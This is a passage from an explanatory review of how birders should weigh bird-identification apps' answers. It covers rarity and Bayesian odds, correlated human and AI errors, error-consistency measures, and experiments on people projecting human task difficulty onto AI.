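Suppose a bird must be one of two similar species, and one of them is 20 times rarer than the other at that place and time of year. The picture favours the rare one by 4 to 1, meaning that the rare species is four times as likely as the common one to produce a picture like this. The odds in favour of the rare species are then:

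(1/20) × 4 = 1/5

Odds of 1 to 5 equal a probability of 1/6, or about 17%. An app that used only the picture would score the rare species at 80%, so P6 would be right to reject its answer.

Difficulty matters here because it affects how strong the picture's evidence is. The rare species is the better answer only if the picture favours it by more than 20 to 1. A clear photograph of a male Northern Cardinal could easily do that, so someone who photographs one far outside its range should take the identification seriously. Two streaky sparrows may look so similar that the picture favours neither, and then the answer depends almost entirely on location. The rarity rule therefore deserves the most weight for the same birds that the difficulty rule covers.

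A user can also count rarity twice. If the app has already factored in how common each species is, its score for the rare bird will be 17%, or odds of about 1 to 5. A user who adjusts for rarity again multiplies those odds by 1/20 and gets 1 to 100. They will then dismiss the bird as nearly impossible, when it is really there about one time in six.

To avoid this, users need to know how the app used their location. If they didn't provide it, they should take full account of a species' rarity. If the app only removes species that don't occur in the area, as Merlin does, they should still allow for how uncommon each remaining species is. If the app weights every species by local frequency, the score already reflects rarity, and users shouldn't adjust it again.

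Suppose an app displays an accurate confidence figure for each photograph, so that answers at 90% are right nine times in ten. A figure of 90% for a sparrow already reflects how much sparrows look alike, so a user who lowers it because sparrows are hard to identify is counting the difficulty twice.

Lawrence and colleagues found that every model they tested identified more species correctly when they limited its choices to birds likely to occur in the area. But this made the general-purpose chatbots worse at recognising when nobody could identify the species from a picture.

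### What agreement is worth

Users often feel reassured when the app names the species they had in mind. This agreement should reassure them less if they and the app tend to make the same mistakes.

If two judges each choose correctly between two equally common species 75% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 56.25% of cases (0.75 × 0.75) and both are wrong in 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25). They agree in 62.5% of cases, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time (56.25/62.5). If they always err on the same cases, they always agree and are right 75% of the time, so the second judge adds no information.

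Suppose that, for the expert and the original app, each of the 20 brown birds could be either of two equally likely species. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where the app misidentifies every bird that the expert misidentifies. Where the table shows half a photograph, the number is an average.

| | Independent errors | App shares all the expert's errors |
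|---|---|---|
| Photographs on which they agree | 14 | 17 |
| Their answer is right | 13.5 (96%) | 15 (88%) |
| Photographs on which they disagree | 6 | 3 |
| The expert is right | 4.5 (75%) | 3 (100%) |

If the expert's and the app's errors are independent, the expert should still prefer their own answer when the app disagrees, but their confidence should drop from 90% to 75%. If the threshold for naming a species is 80%, they should record those six birds as "sparrow species". If the errors are shared, the expert should ignore the disagreement. Disagreement from an app that is less accurate than the user can still be a good reason to hesitate, so the rule "experts should override the app" is too simple.

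When the thing being identified is rare, independent agreement can be much stronger evidence than a single report. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, but independent flags from both mean an 83.1% chance. Two independent reports of a rare sparrow would reinforce each other in the same way, but not if both came from the same misleading photograph.

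Amin and colleagues model this by treating the person's knowledge and the AI's as collections of separate clues. Their overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. They study someone who ignores the overlap and treats the AI as an independent source, a mistake called correlation neglect. Even a weak AI helps this person if the overlap is less than half, but if it is more than half, a weak AI makes their decisions worse because they count the shared clues twice.

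The harm can occur even when the AI is as accurate as the person. In their formula, if prior knowledge is also equally informative and the overlap is 85%, the person's expected squared error rises from 0.50 alone to about 0.52 after seeing the AI's answer. Someone who allowed for the overlap would reduce it to about 0.48. The model concerns estimating a number, so the cut-off of one half doesn't apply directly to naming species.

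Radiologists seem to make this mistake in practice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Accuracy was measured as agreement with a panel of five experienced radiologists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. The participants gave the AI too little weight and treated its predictions as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show that the first error alone would still have left them better off with the AI than without it, but the second can make a diagnosis worse. Patients' clinical histories, which the AI didn't have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

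A birder's agreement with the app is stronger evidence for an identification when the birder also used information the app didn't have, such as the bird's song or how it fed. A birder who has only looked at the photograph has the same visual evidence as the app, though they may interpret it differently.

### Measuring reliance against a rational user

RAIR and RSR score decisions in hindsight, so they can penalise people for things they couldn't have known. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information available at the time. In the example, a novice who accepts all of the app's answers adopts about seven wrong ones. Each counts as over-reliance under the usual definition, but a novice who knows only whether a bird is distinctive or brown has no better way to choose between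 the app and a guess.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces hindsight with a comparison to an imaginary rational decision-maker. This person sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each source is right in such circumstances, and picks the answer with the higher expected score. That expected score is the benchmark, and the baseline is the score from always following whichever source is better overall. The gap between the two is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

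Knowing how hard a case is improves the choice between two sources only when the more accurate source differs between easy and hard cases. In the example of the 100 photographs, suppose the only clue is whether the bird is distinctive or brown. The novice's baseline, from always following the app, is 93.4, and the benchmark is the same because the app is more accurate than the novice on both groups. The expert's baseline and benchmark are both 97.2, because the clue doesn't change whom the expert should follow either. With the app that is equally accurate on both groups, the expert's benchmark rises to about 97.9, because the expert should now switch sources on the brown birds.

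Guo and colleagues also distinguish reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a user and an app disagree about ten warblers. The user saw the tail on four and is right about those, while the app is right about the other six. A rational user would follow the app on those six and get all ten right, while a user who always followed the app would get six right.

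Suppose Ana and Ben each identify eight birds correctly. Ana follows the app on eight birds, including two whose tails she saw, so she relies on it too much. Ben follows it on six, which is the right number, but he saw the tail of one of these, and he rejects the app's correct answer on another bird. Ana would benefit from a warning to trust the app less often, but Ben needs help telling which answers to trust.

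This distinction changed how Guo and colleagues read earlier experiments. In one, people answered US law school admission test questions with help from an AI of similar accuracy. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people followed it too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained almost nothing by consulting their answers. The participants were in the same position as the novice with the sparrows. Guo and colleagues' main method for estimating the benchmark from limited data tends to set it too high, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method.

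*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, presents a framework for measuring how much an AI could add to the information in a person's own answers. By this measure, with the 80% threshold, the app has a small value for the expert's 20 brown birds if its errors are independent of the expert's. Alone, the expert makes two wrong records, for a loss of 2. With the app, the expert can name the 14 birds on which they agree and record the other six as "sparrow species", which reduces the loss to 1.7. If the app shares all the expert's errors, the loss stays at 2 and the app adds nothing. In the group's experiment, people improved more over working alone when the AI had more information that their own answers lacked.

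The right decision depends heavily on the user's skill, so it matters whom researchers study. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and only two used people with experience of the subject or AI.

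## Whether classifiers fail on the same species as people

People are justified in doubting the app more on little brown birds only if it is worse at identifying them, as the first app was in the example of the 100 photographs. Researchers can check this by comparing real classifiers' mistakes with people's.

### How often people misidentify similar species

In *Seeing rare birds where there are none*, Bouillard, White and colleagues gave 2,697 people an online quiz with pictures of six common British birds. Self-rated novices identified 35% of the pictures correctly and self-rated experts 95%. Across all participants, the error rate, which included "don't know" answers, was 44% for starlings, 27% for greenfinches, 21% for chaffinches, 18% for house sparrows, 11% for robins and 9% for blue tits. The house sparrow figure is too low to compare with the others, because the researchers accepted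 "sparrow" as a correct answer but required the exact species for the other birds.

Those six birds don't look much alike. Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2016) set a harder task in *Species identification by experts and non-experts*. They showed people two field-guide images of bumblebees and asked whether both showed the same species. Accuracy was below 60%, not far above guessing, and experts did about as well as non-experts. But in *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs*, trained experts working from suitable photographs agreed with identifications of the actual specimens 95.1% of the time.

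When species look alike, people who misidentify them often give the same wrong answer. *Crowdsourcing snake identification with online communities of professional herpetologists* analysed 963 photographs, with at least 68 answers for each. Between 4% and 94% of answers were correct, depending on the photograph. For one picture of a Mojave rattlesnake, 57 of 79 answers named the same other rattlesnake and 9 were right. In *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, volunteers identified African animals in automatic camera pictures. Their combined answers were right for every giraffe but only half of the aardwolves, and they also mostly confused animals of similar size, shape and colour.

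A user who follows the difficulty rule has to judge which species are hard, and that judgment can also be wrong. In *Using Bumble Bee Watch to investigate the accuracy and perception*, experts' rankings of how easy each bumblebee species is to identify didn't match how often users' identifications were correct, although they did match a second measure of accuracy.

### Where classifiers go wrong

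Lawrence and colleagues collected photographs that nobody could identify to species. They also tested AI models on 31,885 bird pictures that people had identified. The models had to choose from 3,442 species worldwide without being given the location of the picture. BioCLIP is a network trained on labelled pictures of living things, and the other two models in this table are general-purpose.

| Model | Correct species | Correct genus |
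|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 52.8% |
| BioCLIP | 17.0% | 57.0% |

If every correct species also counts as a correct genus, Gemini named the right species in only about a quarter of the pictures where it had the right genus. So much of its difficulty was in separating close relatives, as it is for people. Some of the wrong genera may also have been look-alikes, since similar species such as Song and Savannah Sparrows can belong to different genera. Stronger models have since appeared. Location would also have helped, as range maps raised the models' average score from 57 to 88 on a measure that combines accuracy and detail.

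Specialised classifiers do much better, but their developers usually publish averages, which don't show how well the classifiers do on hard species such as sparrows. According to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026), its January 2026 model covered 112,613 species and other groups. A 2024 version, described in iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!*, had an average accuracy of 90.7%.

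Average accuracy can even exclude confusion between look-alike species. *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026), which describes a bird-strike warning system, merged three pairs of species into single categories to avoid confusion: Eastern and Western Meadowlarks, Barn and Cliff Swallows, and Ring-billed and Laughing Gulls. The classifier's 92.8% accuracy therefore doesn't count mix-ups within these pairs as errors.

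Where researchers do report confusions between particular species, many are familiar to birders. In *QuIC* (2026), two standard network designs misclassified eight and nine pictures of American Crows and Common Ravens, which are both all black, and seven or eight pictures of Arctic and Common Terns. A new design made only two mistakes on the crows and ravens and one on the terns, so a pair that is hard for one network may be fairly easy for another. In *Errors in aerial survey count data*, trained observers who counted waterbirds from aircraft also had difficulty telling gull and tern species apart. eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media* shows the Merlin app making a similar mistake, suggesting Gray Flycatcher for a photograph of a Dusky Flycatcher.

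A classifier's errors can be mostly near misses, with a few exceptions. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, used an older network that identified 85.8% of the CUB-200 test pictures correctly and had the right species among its ten most likely answers for 98.6%. The species it wrongly named often looked so similar to the bird in the picture that people accepted the answer. But it also labeled a Green Jay as an Indigo Bunting, a mistake few birders would make. Its earlier training on iNaturalist pictures made a large difference, as a network of the same design that had started from ImageNet's general pictures scored only 63%.

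### How researchers measure shared errors

Researchers need to measure difficulty in the same way for people and AI to compare the two. Spitzer and colleagues point out that researchers commonly judge how hard an image is for a classifier by the probabilities it outputs, but how hard it is for people by how much a group's answers vary. The classifier has also learned from its training data how common each category is, which participants usually don't know.

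A simpler approach is to give people and the classifier the same images and compare which ones each gets wrong. The usual measure is error consistency, for which *LAION-C* (2025) gives this formula:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of images on which the person and the classifier are both right or both wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share we would expect from their accuracies if their errors were independent. κ is 1 if they fail on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative if they tend to fail on different images.

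Suppose a person identifies 80 of 100 birds correctly and an app identifies 90. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 72 birds and both wrong on 2, so *p*ₑ is 0.74. If both are instead wrong on 7 birds, both are right on 77, so *p*ₒ is 0.84 and κ is 0.10/0.26, or about 0.38.

For a user, the more important question is how much more often the app fails on the birds that people get wrong. With the same two accuracies, different values of κ give these error rates:

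| κ | App's error rate on the 20 birds the person got wrong | App's error rate on the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 3.5% |
| 0.62 | 50% | 0% |

Even at a κ of 0.2, the app is more than three times as likely to be wrong on a bird the person got wrong as on one the person got right. The difficulty rule can therefore be useful even when κ looks low.

The last row shows the highest κ possible in this example, because the app makes only half as many errors as the person. If the app made only one error, on a bird the person also got wrong, κ would be 0.08. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that κ necessarily approaches 0 as a model approaches perfect accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes some of the low consistency between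 people and networks in earlier work to their different accuracies. So a low κ for a very accurate app doesn't mean that its few errors are on birds that people find easy.

### Results on everyday images

Most of these comparisons use pictures of ordinary objects, often distorted to make people fail. *LAION-C* found a κ of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared 20 models with people on questions about images, and the highest values were about 0.4. People's errors matched each other's more closely, with a κ of up to 0.63. This fell below 0.4 when people saw the image only briefly.

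Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distorted images by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy and measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Overall, people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. Under mild distortion, though, several models' misclassification agreement with people came close to the level between people.

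*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed earlier data and confirmed that people are more consistent with each other than models are with people. But the estimates for individual models were too imprecise to show which model was most humanlike.

People also differ a good deal from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and models group visual elements, κ between pairs of the ten observers ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

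A classifier's confidence is also only loosely related to how difficult people find an image. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between eight models' uncertainty and people's disagreement about pictures of objects and faces. For half of the object pictures, people gave more than one plausible label while all the models predicted the same one.

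These results suggest that the overlap is partial. They mostly concern image difficulty, since people don't confuse a clear picture of a dog with one of a chair. But the difficulty rule is about category difficulty, so we need comparisons on similar species.

### Results on similar species

One of the closest comparisons, species by species, is on bees. Suzuki-Ohno, Westfechtel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning increases the availability of organism photographs taken by citizens*, asked 50 biologists to identify nine photographs each from a Japanese public survey, and trained a network on pictures from the same survey. The biologists were right 53.7% of the time and the network 83.4%. For each species, the researchers calculated an F-score, which is high only if most photographs of that species get the right name and most uses of the name are correct. Here are six of the 12 categories:

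| Species | Biologists' F-score | Network's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| *Apis mellifera* (domestic honey bee) | 78.8% | 95.4% |
| *Bombus diversus* | 67.9% | 92.3% |
| *Bombus ardens* | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| *Bombus ignitus* | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| *Apis cerana* (native honey bee) | 40.0% | 92.1% |
| *Bombus ussurensis* | 14.3% | 16.7% |

The rank correlation between the two scores across all 12 categories is about 0.75, so the bees that were harder for the biologists were mostly harder for the network too. Both confused female *B. ardens* with female *B. ignitus*, which are both black with an orange tail. The clearest exception is the native honey bee, which the biologists often mistook for the domestic one but the network rarely misidentified.

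The correlation is only a rough estimate. The biologists gave about 450 answers, an average of fewer than 40 per category, and they didn't see the same set of photographs as the network. They also did worst on bees that live in limited areas or at high elevations, so rarity, rather than resemblance, may explain part of the correlation.

This gives the difficulty rule some support but also shows its limits. A biologist who trusted the network less on native honey bees would have doubted it on one of the species it identified best. The network also had a higher F-score than the biologists in all 12 categories, so even where less trust was warranted, replacing its answer with a biologist's guess would rarely have been justified.

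*Automated real-time surveillance of Bithynia snails using a comparative YOLO based approach* compared AI models with human experts on three very similar snails, one of them *Bithynia siamensis goniomphalos*. The models classified 74.5% of the snails correctly and the experts 48.3%, so the group was hard for both. But their errors were nearly opposite. The experts misidentified 300 snails of the other two kinds as *goniomphalos*. The models never made this mistake, but they failed to recognise 106 snails that were *goniomphalos*. A user who knew only that these snails are hard to tell apart would doubt all the models' answers equally, even though the models were always correct when they answered *goniomphalos*.

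Results on plants are also mixed. *Development of a system for the automated identification of herbarium specimens* checked several pairs of plants that experts often confuse and found that the AI confused them in the same way. However, experts mostly confuse plants within one genus, while the AI's alternatives were often more distantly related. In 41.6% of the images it identified correctly, its next four choices all came from other genera. *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (2025) describes an older contest in which experts and machines tried to identify the same 75 plant observations. The experts' accuracy ranged from 61% to 96%, and the best systems beat five of them. Each side identified plants that the other missed. Two of the plants that experts missed were cultivated, probably varieties that look different from the wild form.

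No public study seems to have correlated human and app errors species by species for a bird app in everyday use. The Cornell Lab also doesn't appear to publish Merlin's accuracy for each species, but it does have a measure of human difficulty. According to All About Birds' *About BirdWise*, birders at the Lab rated how similar species look to one another so that a quiz could start with easy questions and get harder. Researchers could check whether Merlin most often confuses the pairs rated most similar. Until someone does this, the difficulty rule for Merlin rests on evidence from other classifiers and on what we know about why they fail.

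### Why the same species can be hard for both

The simplest reason classifiers and people might fail on the same species is that the photograph may not show the mark that separates two species, such as the yellow spots in a Yellow Warbler's tail. Some species also look so similar that birders need to hear them to tell them apart. Lawrence and colleagues found that when AI models in one test declined to name a species, their explanations almost never mentioned the missing song. They usually cited poor image quality, even when the photograph was good and the problem was the species.

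Networks also learn from labels that people supply. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 22% of the ImageNet pictures labelled "crane" showed herons and egrets, which people often confuse with cranes. A network trained on these pictures learns to call some herons cranes. If the test pictures have the same wrong labels, these errors count as correct, so the network's measured accuracy can be too high for the species that people confuse.

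Rarity can also make a species hard for both people and classifiers. People have less practice with birds they seldom see, and developers have fewer photographs of them. iNaturalist adds a species to its model only once the species has around 100 photographs from 60 observations. The bird-strike system leaves out Savannah Sparrows because its developers couldn't find enough pictures of them.

Some of these causes support the difficulty rule more than others. A missing mark affects every classifier that works from the picture alone, but better labels and more photographs can make a species easy for an app while it stays hard for people. Song Sparrows are common and birders photograph them often, so an app may identify them much more accurately than their reputation for difficulty suggests.

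### Why difficulty can differ

Networks can pick up small details that people overlook. In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me*, Chang, Pang and colleagues (2021) asked people to match a bird to one of five pictures, then highlighted the parts of the bird that a trained network had found most useful. With the highlights, participants chose correctly on 53% of the 2,407 trials they had first got wrong. Choosing at random among the other four pictures would have been right 25% of the time, so a second guess explains only part of the improvement.

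Developers can also make a species harder or easier for a classifier by how they divide the categories. Male *B. ardens* bumblebees are yellow and females are black, and Suzuki-Ohno and colleagues' network at first had to learn both as one category. When the researchers split several species by colour, the network's F-score for *B. ussurensis* rose from 16.7% to 80.0%, even though its own category hadn't changed, partly because the network stopped mistaking *B. ussurensis* for *B. ardens*. The round percentages suggest very few test photographs of *B. ussurensis*, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A bird app that puts male and female cardinals in one category might have similar trouble, which users couldn't detect by looking at the bird.

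Other failures come from the background or from changes to the image. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes a classifier that called an ibex a parachute because the animal stood against a cloudy blue sky. Another network in the study, since outperformed by newer ones, was right on 76% of ordinary photographs but only 24% of black-and-white sketches. Adding a small patch designed to fool it lowered its accuracy on photographs to 55%. A birder who worries only about sparrows and female warblers would not expect an app to misidentify a male cardinal in an unusual setting or pose.

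A species may also be missing from the app's list because the developers had too few photographs of it. Anyone with a field guide can sometimes identify such a bird easily, but an app that must choose from its list will always give it another species' name.

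## Experiments on what people expect an AI to find hard

Two of the interviewed birders, P4 and P15, assumed that a bird people struggle to identify would also be hard for Merlin. The assumption has some basis, because classifiers also have difficulty with some of the similar species that people find hard. Several researchers have asked people to predict when an AI will succeed, to find out how common this assumption is and how it affects people's opinion of an AI.

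Before these experiments, Mueller (2020) proposed in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* that people expect an AI's intelligence to resemble their own, and are then surprised by how image classifiers behave. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) report from their earlier work that people tend to assume a classifier decides the way they themselves do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) studied the role of difficulty in the most detail in *Human Learning about AI*, which introduced the term "human projection".

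### Why an easy mistake looks worse

Dreyfuss and Raux start with a model of how people judge one another, in which a person's chance of success at a task rises with their ability in the subject and falls with the task's difficulty. Designers of school tests use models of this kind, from item response theory, to estimate pupils' ability from their answers.

In this model, failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, because able people often fail hard tasks but almost never fail easy ones.

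Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a bird app is either good or poor, and a user thinks both are equally likely. A good app identifies 99% of robins and 70% of sparrows correctly, and a poor one identifies 90% of robins and 30% of sparrows. The user then checks one of the app's answers and updates by Bayes' rule:

| What the user learns | Probability that the app is good | Expected accuracy on the next sparrow |
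|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| It named a sparrow correctly | 70% | 58% |
| It named a robin correctly | 52% | 51% |
| It misnamed a sparrow | 30% | 42% |
| It misnamed a robin | 9% | 34% |

The misnamed robin lowers the user's expectations for *sparrows* by 16 percentage points, twice as much as a misnamed sparrow does.

This reasoning is sound if the app finds the same birds hard as people do. Dreyfuss and Raux describe a user who assumes so, wholly or in part, with this formula:

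perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

The parameter λ is the degree of projection. At λ = 1, the user judges the AI's tasks exactly as if a person were doing them, and at λ = 0, the user knows which tasks are actually hard for the AI. If an app fails equally often on robins and sparrows, an error on either bird is equally strong evidence against the app, but a user with a high λ will treat the robin error as stronger evidence than it is.

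### Predicting ChatGPT's maths results

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty didn't predict an AI's performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international maths test for pupils from fourth grade to high school, and gave them to adults online and to ChatGPT 3.5. The adults got 67% right and ChatGPT 82%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including ones that almost everybody could solve.

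The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems, gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the person had solved each one, and earned money for accurate predictions. The researchers did not mention difficulty in the instructions, and they did not tell the people predicting ChatGPT about the human test-takers.

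On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem and a person 64%. But they still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. For every 10-point rise in human difficulty, their predictions fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, which was too high for the easy ones and too low for the hard ones.

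The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep, possibly because people only partly project human difficulty onto it. It could also be flatter because participants thought ChatGPT was very good at maths and so expected it to solve most of the hard problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, the slope for people was 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have thought of ChatGPT much as they would a person who is good at maths.

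Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023, and current models are far better at maths. They warn that its scores are not a general finding about which tasks are hard for AI. Their result concerns people's beliefs, so it doesn't depend on how good the newest model is. However, they collected those beliefs in December 2023, and people who have used AI a lot since then may have different ones.

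Dreyfuss and Raux also decline to call projection a bias. A user who knows almost nothing about how an AI works can reasonably start by expecting it to perform as people would. This becomes a problem if the user never revises that expectation.

### What people conclude from one mistake

In another part of the experiment, participants predicted whether ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and then revised their prediction. As the model implies, their expectations fell further when ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one, but the researchers estimate that the difference was only about 5 points. They estimate that a success on a hard problem raised expectations by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one.

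One explanation they suggest is that people also generalise directly between similar tasks. A failure on one hard problem would lower their expectations for the next because the two are alike, which would partly offset their tendency to excuse failures on hard problems. The same could happen with birds. If an app misnames a Song Sparrow, users have a more direct reason to doubt it on a Savannah Sparrow than if it misnames a robin, even if the sparrow error reflects less badly on the app overall.

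There is older evidence that errors on easy tasks also change what people do. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with an automated aid. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In their second, it erred either only on difficult trials or on both kinds. In both experiments, people who had seen errors on easy trials trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, and they performed worse overall. This is close to the case of the misnamed robin, since errors on easy trials led people to reject help on difficult ones, where they needed it.

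In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) studied how people judge an AI's mistakes when safety is at stake. In each of three experiments, 33 people without special expertise watched image sequences of people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted everyone it detected. They rated its performance from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the average rating was 95 when the AI found everyone, 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 54 when it missed someone in plain sight.

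Participants therefore made only a small allowance for difficulty. They rated the AI at about 70 even when the person it missed was barely visible. They also gave it no extra credit for spotting people who were hard to see, apparently because they started from full marks and subtracted points for errors.

The position of the missed person mattered much more, even though Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger. Among the hard-to-see people, missing someone on the tracks right in front of the train brought the rating down to 36, while missing someone far away and off the tracks left it at 82. The 12-point difference between the two kinds of miss is therefore hard to interpret, because people who are hard to see are often far away and in less danger. The obvious misses also often involved the AI losing someone it had already found. For an amateur birder, by contrast,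 misnaming a robin is no more dangerous than misnaming a sparrow.

The AI's answer itself can also make a mistake look bad. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with a real parenting-advice chatbot. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. One group saw mistakes a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw equally useless answers further off the subject, such as a discussion of baby food brands.

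The stranger mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the others. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen the stranger ones chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group had used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the second. Those last percentages represent few people, but experiments rarely measure what participants do afterwards. Merlin users may similarly lose more trust when the app mistakes a wren for a hummingbird than when it mistakes it for another species of wren, though both records are wrong.

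### Choosing which tasks to give the AI

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that full projection can keep people from learning where an AI is strong, even after they see many results. Suppose an AI outperforms people on hard tasks but not on easy ones. A user who sees it succeed on the hard tasks concludes that it is more able than a person and must therefore be better at the easy tasks too, so they end up relying on it for everything. If it first disappoints them, they rely on it for nothing. They never settle on using it for only one kind of task, even when that would be best.

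In their experiment, participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw whether the one they chose had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to choose a person for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. The expert birder was in the same position with the app that was equally accurate on all birds.

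For one group, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. For the other, it was just a "black box". At the end, participants decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind:

| | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI for both kinds | 34% | 15% |
| Chose the AI only for the hard problems (the best policy) | 55% | 73% |

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people project less onto an AI that seems less human. The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which could by itself make them use it less. But the difference in full adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for those expectations.

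The improvement in choosing the best policy is less certain. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, and in an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box reduced full adoption without making the best choice more common. Many people in that sample seem to have misjudged which problems were hard for humans. For the second sample, the researchers labelled the two kinds of problem "grade school" and "high school". A bird app would need similar labels for its users to benefit in the same way, since beginners often don't know which species are hard to identify.

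### How far people treat an AI like a person

Not every experiment has found strong projection. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. Those who received no feedback expected another person to beat them by 0.8 questions per set and an AI to beat them by 3.0.

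When these participants thought they had done badly on a set, they expected other people to do worse on it too, but their estimates for the AI hardly changed. The apparent conflict with the maths experiment may come from how the studies measured difficulty. Kelly and colleagues compared the AI's expected score with each participant's estimate of their own performance, while Dreyfuss and Raux used how hard a problem was for people in general. Someone who knows nothing about art history can find a question about it hard without believing that the question itself is hard. Participants may also have thought of trivia as something a computer can simply store.

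P1's difficulty rule applied to birds that people in general find hard. A beginner who can't identify a Blue Jay probably doesn't conclude that the app will struggle with it. The maths experiment is therefore the better comparison for this rule, while the trivia experiment better fits users who judge difficulty only by whether they can identify the bird themselves.

In some other ways, people seem to reason about AI much as they reason about each other. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people assumed an AI would choose what they themselves would choose to about the same extent as they assumed this of other people, but they predicted other people's choices more accurately. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people one answer from a person or a language model and asked whether the same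 person or model would get another question right. More confident predictions about a person were more often correct, but the link between confidence and accuracy was less clear for language models.

Predicting an image classifier's mistakes is also hard. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label pictures as showing baseball. The classifier was right on 14 of every 20 pictures, so a participant who always predicted success would have scored 14. People who saw only the picture averaged 12 to 13.4 in each round, even though they learned the true result every time. They labelled about 98% of the pictures correctly themselves. In the last round, people who also saw four pictures that the classifier treated as similar averaged 14.3, barely better than always predicting success.

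*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports more optimistic results from eight experiments, in which people could often work out which label a classifier had given to an image designed to fool it. But the participants knew the classifier had produced a label and only had to say which one. Similarly, a birder might easily guess that an app would confuse a Savannah Sparrow with a Song Sparrow without knowing how often it does.

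### How trust changes over many birds

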